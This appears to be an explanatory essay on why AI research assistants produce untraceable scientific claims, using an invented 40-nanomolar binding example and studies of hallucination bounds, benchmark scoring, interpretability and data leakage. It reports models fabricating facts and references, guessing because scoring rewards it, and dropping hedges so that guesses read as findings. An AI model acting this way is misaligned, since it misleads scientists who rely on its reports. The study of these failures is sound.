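# AI-generated scientific claims with no traceable source: why they are hard to verify and how to test them

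## What it means for a scientific claim to have a source

AI research assistants are programs that search papers, analyse data and draft text for scientists. Their output sometimes includes a specific finding, number or hypothesis that nobody can trace to a paper, dataset or any other record. A scientist who meets such a claim has to work out whether it is true and how it got into the output.

In an invented example, a biochemist asks an AI assistant about a protein, X, and a small molecule, Y, and the reply includes the sentence "Protein X binds Y at 40 nanomolar." The number is a dissociation constant, the concentration of Y at which half of the X molecules have a Y attached. Smaller numbers mean tighter binding, and 40 nanomolar is tight enough to interest someone looking for a drug. The reply gives no reference, and the biochemist spends an afternoon searching literature databases without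 finding one.

A number like this normally has a *source*, a recorded item (a paper, a dataset, a log entry, a message) that states the claim or the evidence for it. The claim's *provenance* is the chain of records showing where it came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. A claim is *traceable* if a reader can follow it to a source that supports it. A reference to a real paper about some other protein would look like a source but wouldn't support the claim. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists verification, credit and provenance among the functions of citation in scholarly work, all of which the biochemist lacks here.

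### The systems involved

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. The predictions rest on statistical patterns in its training data, as Shao explains in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025). Training data is the text and other material used to set the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. After training, the model uses those parameters and no longer has the documents. Mossel writes in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) that current models also keep no mapping from a stretch of output back to the documents that supported it. A 1998 paper could therefore shape the parameters, and a number from it could appear in the model's output years later without the paper's name.

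Many assistants use retrieval, which means fetching documents during a task and adding them to the model's input. Retrieval leaves an imperfect record of where a claim came from, because the model may rely on a document without citing it or cite one it barely used.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as search, code and file storage. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes assistants, which work under close human direction, from agentic systems, which plan and carry out research workflows of many steps. For the biochemist, this means a stray figure could have entered at more points in an agentic system's work. The run log records the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, code, data and outputs of one task. It does not cover the model's training data, so the "40 nanomolar" figure could have come from there even if the log shows no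 source for it.

### Four possible origins

The number may come from an **uncited public source**. Somebody measured the binding and published it, and the model reproduced the figure without the reference. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. The user may have supplied the document and overlooked what was in it, a retrieval tool may have fetched it, or the model may have reproduced the content from its parameters. Only the first two leave a record in a run log.

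In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for overlap between existing work and 50 research documents generated by language models. The experts judged twelve of the documents (24%) to be paraphrases or significant borrowings. None of the twelve acknowledged the original, and plagiarism detectors missed them. Twelve is a small count, and people told to look for overlap will find more of it than an ordinary reviewer would. That difference also suggests that ordinary review misses such borrowing.

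A second possibility is **inference**, where the claim follows from recorded premises but no single document states it. For example, one paper might report that a close relative of Y binds at 400 nanomolar, and another might show that the one chemical group by which Y differs tightens binding tenfold in proteins of this family. King recounts a respectable example from 1986, when Don Swanson connected separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. No publication had linked fish oil to the disorder directly.

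**Leakage** occurs when a claim, or a strong hint of it, reaches the agent through a channel that nobody declared or permitted. For example, a colleague's unpublished measurement may sit in a shared folder that the agent can read. The claim then has a source, but the biochemist doesn't know that it was involved. Even a file name such as "XY_40nM_final" can be enough of a hint.

A **fabrication** is a specific claim produced without evidence for it. The word does not imply intent to deceive. Sentences about proteins and the molecules they bind usually contain a number, and a system that predicts likely words can supply a typical one, such as 40, that is not based on any measurement.

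Real cases can mix these. An agent might retrieve a genuine value for a related protein and then apply a conversion rule it made up.

### Truth and origin are separate questions

A scientific claim can lack a source without being false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, distinguishes the two problems. It uses "factuality" for correctness against the world, and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and at the end of 2024 someone asks it where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" is wrong, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. Now suppose someone gives the model a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. If the model answers "Paris", it is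 hallucinating, even though the games really were in Paris, because the answer contradicts the document.

Hallucination in this sense is close to fabrication but not quite the same, because it depends on whether a text is consistent with a body of documents, whereas fabrication depends on how the text was produced. A model could guess 40 nanomolar and happen to match an obscure paper that left no trace in its parameters. The output would then be consistent with the training data but still a fabrication.

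Every origin is compatible with either truth value:

| Origin of "40 nanomolar" | How it could be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Uncited public source | The published measurement was sound | The paper was wrong, or a later correction got lost |
| Inference | The premises hold and the step carries over to X | The tenfold rule fails for this protein |
| Leakage | The colleague's result was good, as leaked results often are | The file held a preliminary value that the lab later dropped |
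| Fabrication | Luck | The usual outcome |

The bottom row does not require extraordinary luck. Suppose that affinities for pairs like X and Y are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 to 10,000 nanomolar, and that a guess counts as right if it is within a factor of two of the true value. A guess of 40 is right if the true value is between 20 and 80. That window spans log₁₀(80/20) ≈ 0.6 units on a scale of 4, so the guess has about a 15% chance of being right. If real values cluster around a typical figure and the model has learned that figure, its guesses will be right more often.

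Mathematics shows most clearly that a claim's correctness is separate from its source, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who thought of it. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, an agent Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Mathematicians could mark 200 of the answers right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The longest and hardest step was then to find out whether the solutions already existed in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. Before publication, the count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five because of earlier work in the literature, not errors in the mathematics. Formal verification, in which a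 computer checks each step of a proof, would not have helped, since it tests only correctness. The biochemist is worse off than these mathematicians, because a bare number, unlike a proof, comes with no evidence to check.

### Why a missing source is hard to interpret

All four origins can produce the same seven words, so a reader cannot tell a remembered measurement from an invented one by its grammar, its confident tone or its number of digits.

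The empty search is some evidence against an uncited public source. Suppose the biochemist starts by giving each of the four origins a probability of 25%, and her search would find a public source, if there were one, 70% of the time. When it finds nothing, the probability of an uncited public source drops to about 9%. The probabilities of the other three rise to about 30% each, and the search doesn't help her choose among them, because she would expect it to find nothing in all three cases.

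Seven in ten may also be too high. In the Erdős database, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke found published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as known. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and Feng and colleagues note that its authors seemed unaware of having resolved an Erdős problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Problem 397, which AI systems "solved" around the turn of 2026, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where few people would look for a research result.

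*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) offers a good example of how to report a search that found nothing: "no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". Kevin Barreto, who worked on the result and is also one of Feng's co-authors, nevertheless stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

Searching the training data directly would settle more, but outsiders can rarely do it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may reflect a stricter test, since more than half of the indicators were new. IBM was the main exception, with a score of 95. Mossel points out that even with access, a search could miss a result because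 the data may contain it in another formulation or language.

Asking the assistant is the easiest check, but a weak one. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search sorted 100 references into valid and invalid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than tossing a coin. Mossel describes how a model's answer can mislead even when it is true. The model reports that it could not find the result by searching, and the human then declares the result new.

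### Why the origin of a true claim matters

Suppose the biochemist measures the binding herself and gets 38 nanomolar. The claimed value of 40 was approximately correct, but some conclusions she might want to draw from it still depend on where it came from.

Earp and colleagues discuss credit at greatest length. They imagine researchers who give ChatGPT fragments of an argument and get back a paragraph that closely tracks Smith (1975), an obscure paper none of them has read. The researchers use the paragraph without citing Smith because they have never heard of her. On this analysis, plagiarism is wrong both because it gives someone unearned credit and because it deprives someone else of credit they earned. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT, even with every prompt attached, addresses the first problem but still leaves Smith uncredited.

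Readers who cannot find a claim's source also miss later corrections to it. If García found an error in Smith's paper in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, a reader who cannot find Smith's paper will miss both the criticism and the repair. The same would hold for the 40 nanomolar figure if a 1998 paper reported it and a 2003 paper attributed it to a contaminated sample.

People also reproduce ideas they have met before in the belief that the ideas are their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. Earp and colleagues accept the parallel with language models and give the example of a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago, forgot her, and passes on her idea as advice. They see two differences. The first is that part of the blame can fall on the colleague, whereas a language model is not the sort of thing one can blame. The second is that what used to happen occasionally in conversation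 may become routine. The second seems more important, but it is an empirical prediction, and they offer no count of cases. Gupta and Pruthi's twelve documents are a start on such a count.

*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) argues that citations record who published first, and that academics make almost no organised effort to record who influenced whom. Yang–Mills theory, for example, is named after the two physicists who published it, but Wolfgang Pauli appears to have had the idea earlier and to have done most of the key calculations. There is evidence that Yang had read a letter of Pauli's on the subject.

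This is hard to dispute as a description of practice, and it changes what the researchers owe Smith. She published first, so under a rule of priority they should cite her whether or not her paper shaped the model's output. Nobody needs to establish the causal link, which matters because Earp and colleagues concede that the resemblance to so obscure a paper might be coincidence. The researchers do owe her a serious search. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* likewise holds whoever uses generated text responsible for every claim in it. The provenance problem remains where a serious search fails, and there the model differs from the forgetful colleague mainly in how often it repeats an idea without its source.

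The source of the assistant's 40 also determines how much it confirms the biochemist's 38. If two estimates each have a standard error of σ, their average has a standard error of σ√((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If σ is 20%, averaging two independent measurements reduces the error to 14%. If the 40 leaked from her own group's folder and rests on the same data as her 38, then ρ is 1 and the error stays at 20%, because she has counted the same data twice. If the assistant inferred the 40 from values that other labs obtained with the same flawed assay, the correlation and the error would fall between those two cases. If the 40 is fabricated, its agreement with her 38 adds no evidence.

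Where a result came from also affects what we can infer from it about the system's ability. Mossel argues that the same output is evidence of plagiarism if someone can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, and of reasoning if no one can. Feng and colleagues faced this problem when three correct solutions from Aletheia turned out to have been published already. They scanned its logs and found no sign that it had pulled the answers directly from the published solutions, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

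Mossel's criterion is too simple, however. A near-duplicate may be in the data without having influenced the output, and the absence of one does not show reasoning when a guess has a 15% chance of success. Ten correct affinities out of ten would make luck an implausible explanation, since independent guesses with a 15% chance each would all be correct only about six times in a billion. They would not rule out leakage, because an assistant that could read the folder with the answers would also get ten out of ten.

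## How a language model makes claims that no document contains

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then predicts the next one. This process produces memorized measurements, sound inferences and fabrications, which differ in what shaped the probabilities.

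### From a question to an invented number

Suppose the training data contained no measurement of protein X binding molecule Y, and the assistant retrieved nothing. But the training data contained thousands of sentences in which some protein binds some molecule at some concentration, so a number is by far the most likely continuation of "Protein X binds Y at". An admission of ignorance is unlikely because published text rarely contains one at that point in a sentence. Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a similar example in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true completion, but a model is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no such retractions.

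Next, the model assigns a probability to each possible number. It might give 6% to "40", 5% each to "10" and "25", and spread the rest over hundreds of other values. The software picks one, say 40, and "nanomolar" follows because papers on such proteins use that unit. The 40 is now part of the input, so later text will tend to fit it. If the biochemist asks how the value was measured, the model may name isothermal titration calorimetry, a common method for such measurements. The text doesn't show that 40 had a probability of only 6%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the same question will produce 40 every time.

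If the training data had contained the measurement several times, the model might have given "40" a probability of 90%. If the data had contained only the two premises from the earlier example (that a relative of Y binds at 400 nanomolar and that a chemical group tightens binding tenfold), the model might have given most of the probability to numbers between 20 and 80.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year. One model placed the degree at Harvard and another at MIT.

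### Why good prediction leads to invented facts

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods about *arbitrary* facts at a certain rate, even if its training data contain no errors. A fact is arbitrary if nobody can work it out from other facts. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where and when. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

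The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if statements it gives a certain probability appear in natural text about that often on average. Training pushes models towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower the error that training minimises.

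Suppose that each statement in a large collection gives one person's birthday, and that 20% of the statements are about people whose birthday is given nowhere else in the collection.

1. The next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being new. This is an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. To see why it works, remove each statement in turn and ask whether the rest of the collection still contains it. For one statement in five the answer is no.
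2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that it has never seen. If it gave them less, its probabilities would not match the text.
3. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and for each person there are 364 false dates and one true one. Almost all of the 20% therefore falls on falsehoods.

In the 2023 version, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads

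hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that all these facts are true, and that the documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change. They also assume that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though they can relax this last condition. Their model generates text without a prompt.

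The 2025 version adds prompts and allows "I don't know" as a valid response. For N training examples its bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With s at 20%, N at 100 million and perfect calibration, the error rate must be at least 18.0%. The same theorem guarantees that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20.1%, so in this setting the bound is nearly exact. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%, because the third term alone takes away almost 12 points.

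Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result that relates writing valid answers to recognising them. They turn a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and test it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. The model's error rate in writing is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For facts that never occurred in training, the classifier can do little better than guess, so its error rate is close to one half and nearly every such answer the model writes is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so the same bound would apply to a model that composed whole documents at once.

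Fabrication is avoidable despite the bound. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise prints "I don't know" never fabricates. It can do this because it isn't calibrated. It prints "I don't know" far more often than such answers appear in its training text.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models, which learn only which item tends to follow which, on sets of 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated. As the share of records seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to 50%. The bound permits this slope of one half, rather than one, because miscalibration also rose.

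They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, with a significant effect in six of eight configurations. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data instead, which increases the share of facts seen once. The test supports Kalai and Vempala's theory in small and artificial settings, and the two were its listed reviewers.

### How far the bound applies to scientific claims

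A scientific measurement can easily be a fact seen once, for example if it appears only in one supplementary table. But the bound is of little use to the biochemist if she needs only the rough size of her number. If any value within a factor of two counts as right, the range from 1 to 10,000 nanomolar contains only about seven distinguishable answers, six of them wrong. The term 2/E is then about 33 percentage points, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from, so the bound falls to zero.

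Binding strengths are also partly predictable, because related proteins tend to bind related molecules in similar ways. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that if many people are "predictable eaters", a model can learn their lunch habits and may hallucinate less about them. The bound applies best to details that no pattern predicts, such as the date of an experiment or the number of a sample.

The once-seen share also fails to explain invented references, the most notorious kind of fabrication. Authors list their papers on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most references should occur several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent references, yet they do, and some invented references have appeared in published papers. In a peer-reviewed successor, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*,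 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This seems plausible, but it is a separate explanation, and the once-seen share can't be used to predict how often it will apply.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

The bound applies to models that have completed only their first training stage, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, which reduces fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models hinders further progress.

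Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 15% chance of being right, like the 40 nanomolar in the earlier calculation, therefore scores 0.15 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses a penalty of 4 points, so answering is better than abstaining only at a confidence above 80%. The 15% guess then scores −3.25 points on average.

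In 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that four other widely used benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining.

Two models can be equally accurate but fabricate at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on facts from a knowledge database, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of entities. But Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained on most of the rest and Gemma almost never abstained. A model can also abstain too often, as GPT-5-Mini did when it declined half of the questions in that benchmark.

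The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues tests how a remedy for guessing affects scores under accuracy grading. Four leading models answered 4,326 short factual questions. With the remedy, each model wrote two independent answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a one-point penalty.

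| Model | Correct, no remedy | Wrong, no remedy | Correct, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds but also lowered its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

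This is good evidence about which behavior the incentive favors, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. A developer can evidently accept slightly lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, even though it scored slightly below the company's earlier o4-mini on accuracy. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong.

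### Recognising a name without having the fact

If training can teach a model to abstain, something inside the model has to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

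They then examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each name. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum of a few components drawn from a large fixed set. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Yellow Submarine" activated the first kind, and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second. The same components distinguished known from unknown names for all four types of entity.

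The researchers also changed these components to test whether they affected the model's answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the component's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. When the researchers strengthened the "known" component, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, whereas it otherwise refused to answer. On average, however, that change reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

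The "unknown" component suppresses the parts of the model that normally copy a player's attributes from the name to the place where the answer begins, which seems to interfere with recall. The researchers found the component in the model before instruction training, yet it controlled refusals in the version trained for conversation. Later training therefore appears to have used an existing signal.

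*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and components that respond to familiar names switch them off. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. According to the researchers, his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper of his.

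The biochemist's question may cause the same failure. If X is a much-studied protein, the model will recognize its name but may have no information about X together with Y, so recognizing the name is poor evidence that the model has the fact. Neither study tested pairs of proteins and molecules, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that answers about obscure properties of famous things deserve particular suspicion.

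### Claims that follow from several documents

Kalai and Vempala's framework distinguishes inference from fabrication less sharply than a scientist would. *Innovation* (2026), which extends the framework, points out that it has no separate notion of truth. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training data come, and every other statement counts as a hallucination. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one that follows from two Wikipedia articles.

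Don Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis of 1986 shows what that definition leaves out. Swanson, an information scientist, looked for cases where one body of literature links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has stated that A is linked to C. He called what he found "undiscovered public knowledge". King says it exists because there are too many relevant papers for any human to read and integrate.

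In the fish-oil case, C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers and toes drops sharply, often in the cold. The literature on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be more viscous than normal, that their platelets clumped easily, and that their small vessels constricted too strongly. These observations were the B terms. A separate literature reported that dietary fish oil, the A term, reduced blood viscosity, platelet clumping, and vessel constriction. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

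His conclusion does not follow by logic alone, because the viscous blood might be a result of the syndrome rather than a cause, or fish oil might change the viscosity too little to matter. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested it in a trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and then exposed them to cold. In patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, fish oil lengthened the median time before an attack from about 31 minutes to about 47. The cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not improve.

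The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis only weakly, and for one group of patients, so the case is a better example of how to find a hypothesis than of a settled treatment. If fish oil made no difference, a split at least as favourable as 5 against 1 would still occur about 12% of the time in groups of that size, by a one-sided exact test.

A language model can make the same connection when both premises are in its input. If one passage says fish oil thins the blood and another says people with Raynaud's have thick blood, a sentence proposing fish oil as a treatment is a likely continuation. The run log then contains both premises. It is harder to establish whether a model can combine facts that appeared separately in its training data, because no record of the premises would exist outside that data.

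### Evidence that models combine facts from training

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave a city an arbitrary label, "City 50337", and further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each stated its distance from one other city. No document gave the real name of City 50337. The models could still identify it as Paris, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They could also answer other questions about it, such as which country it was in.

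The models had to draw on many documents at once, because a single distance could not have identified the city. A city about 340 kilometres from London could be anywhere on a circle around London. A distance of 1,050 kilometres from Madrid narrows this to two points, and a third distance normally leaves only one. One plausible explanation is that treating "City 50337" like "Paris" lowers the prediction error across all the distance documents, so training moves the model towards treating the two names alike.

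In similar tasks from the study, models trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures. The researchers also designed every task so that the documents determined one answer, but scattered scientific papers often don't determine one.

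*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined how ordinary training data affects a model's answers. The study used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an output, on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and a sample of 5 million training documents. It compared 40 factual questions with simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but almost never the answer to a mathematical problem. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example through a formula or code, and the same ones influenced many problems of one type.

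This suggests that a model can apply a learned procedure to numbers even when no document contains the result. In the binding example, the model might take the affinity of a closely related molecule and adjust it for one changed chemical group. But the sample covered only a small part of the training data, and an answer could have been in the rest.

Swanson's pattern seems harder for models than either of these tasks. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) trained models on separate facts about fictional people, such as who someone's spouse was and where that spouse was born. They then asked the models where the first person's spouse was born. When both facts were fictional, models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance, but they succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step. They could also succeed without writing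 it out when one of the two facts was a real one from their original training.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case where the connecting step happens inside the model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates components for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas components with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Facts about Dallas and Texas are very common in training data, which may be why the model can combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

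These results suggest that a model could realistically have produced an untraceable claim by inference. This is most plausible if the premises are well known or the model wrote out its reasoning, and least plausible if the model had to connect two obscure papers without doing so. The biochemist would therefore want to know how widely reported the 400-nanomolar relative was, and whether the assistant could write out its reasoning before it answered.

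Some outputs fall between inference and fabrication. A model that produces 40 because several close relatives of Y bind proteins like X at around 40 has used recorded premises, though weak ones. It has used no evidence about X or Y if it produces 40 only because that number is common in sentences about binding.

### How a guess loses its hedge

A model that infers a value of 40 nanomolar may at first state the uncertainty properly, but an agent's later steps can remove that statement. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long task the agent has to shorten its earlier work. Many agents also save notes in files for later sessions.

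In a hypothetical run, an agent first writes, "A close relative of Y binds X at 400 nM. If the extra group helps as it does in related proteins, Y might bind at around 40 nM, but I have found no measurement." An hour later, its progress summary says "X–Y affinity estimated at 40 nM." It then enters "X–Y: 40 nM" in the affinity column of its notes file. A week later, in another session, the agent opens the file, finds the number beside several real measurements, and writes in a report that X binds Y at 40 nM.

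The agent doesn't need to fabricate anything new at any step. A summary has to leave something out, and a hedge is easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without it. A table with one column for values has no place to record uncertainty. In the last session, the agent has only the file in its input, so if the file gives a number without a hedge, the agent will most likely report it without one. That report is faithful to the input, so it would not count as a hallucination as HalluLens (Bang et al.) defines the term. The agent could also cite the notes file, which looks like a source but contains only the agent's earlier guess.

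If each rewriting has an independent 80% chance of keeping a hedge, the hedge has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five rewritings. A lost hedge rarely comes back, because nothing prompts later rewritings to restore it.

The 80% is only an illustration, but there is evidence that models drop qualifications when they summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. The study covered single summaries of published papers, and mostly measured whether a result about the people in one study became a claim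 about people in general. An agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes might do better or worse.

Keeping every version of the notes would let a reader find the step at which "might" disappeared, but outsiders often can't see such records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems for automated research and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

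## How undisclosed information can reach an AI system

The biochemist's AI assistant may have received the value of 40 nanomolar, or a strong hint of it, without her knowing. Information can enter when a company trains the model, while the model works on a task, or through the people who decide what to ask and which answers to keep. The user usually sees only her prompts and the replies, so someone else holds the records for most of these channels.

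### Before the task

**Memorised publications.** Training data can include theses, patents, conference abstracts and code as well as papers, so a model may have been trained on a result that a specialist would not think to look for. Reproducing that result counts as leakage if somebody has declared that the system did not have the answer, as in a test of whether an AI can rediscover a known result. A paper showing that a method almost works can also help, because a model that has learned the method starts much closer to the answer than the question alone suggests. None of this appears in the run log. Outsiders can only look for the publication and check its date, since a paper that appeared after the company collected the training data cannot have entered this way.

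**User conversations.** Researchers give AI assistants their drafts, unpublished measurements and failed attempts, and a company may use some of this to train later models, depending on the type of account. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out, but that it excludes business products by default. Under a policy announced in 2025, Anthropic may train on conversations from personal accounts if the user allows it.

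A company could use a conversation containing a draft in several ways. It could train a model to predict the text, which would expose the model to the draft. It could also train on the user's reactions. If a mathematician rejects four strategies for a proof and continues with a fifth, the conversation shows which one looked promising, and rewarding similar answers would make a later model more likely to suggest it. Staff could also study conversations to decide what kinds of problem to add to the training, which might pass on a hint without including any of the draft's text.

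Companies often describe such data as "de-identified", meaning that they have removed names, email addresses and other details that point to a person. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the scientific content in place. For example, "Anna's sample from Tuesday bound at 40 nM" becomes "[name]'s sample from [date] bound at 40 nM", which still contains the measurement a competitor would want. De-identification can also destroy provenance, because a company that has deleted the link between a conversation and an account may be unable to find out later whether it trained on a particular user's drafts.

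A model is unlikely to retain a detail that appears only once in billions of training documents. But a researcher who pastes a new version of a manuscript into a chatbot every week for a year supplies about fifty near-copies, which could all enter the training data unless the company removes duplicates. In the blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) complains that AI companies do not explain what using data "to improve model performance" means. He once asked someone at OpenAI whether a secret key typed into one conversation could reappear in another. The person assured him that the company works hard to prevent this but would not describe how. A filter that catches keys would do little to stop a model from restating an idea in different words.

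The user's copy of the conversation shows what she told the company and when, but any record of what went into training stays with the company. Im (2026) explains in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* that the law offers researchers few remedies. The platform writes the terms of service, which may permit it to keep users' inputs for internal use, and some courts treat privacy policies as notices rather than contracts. Trade secret law may not help either if submitting research to the model counts as giving up its secrecy.

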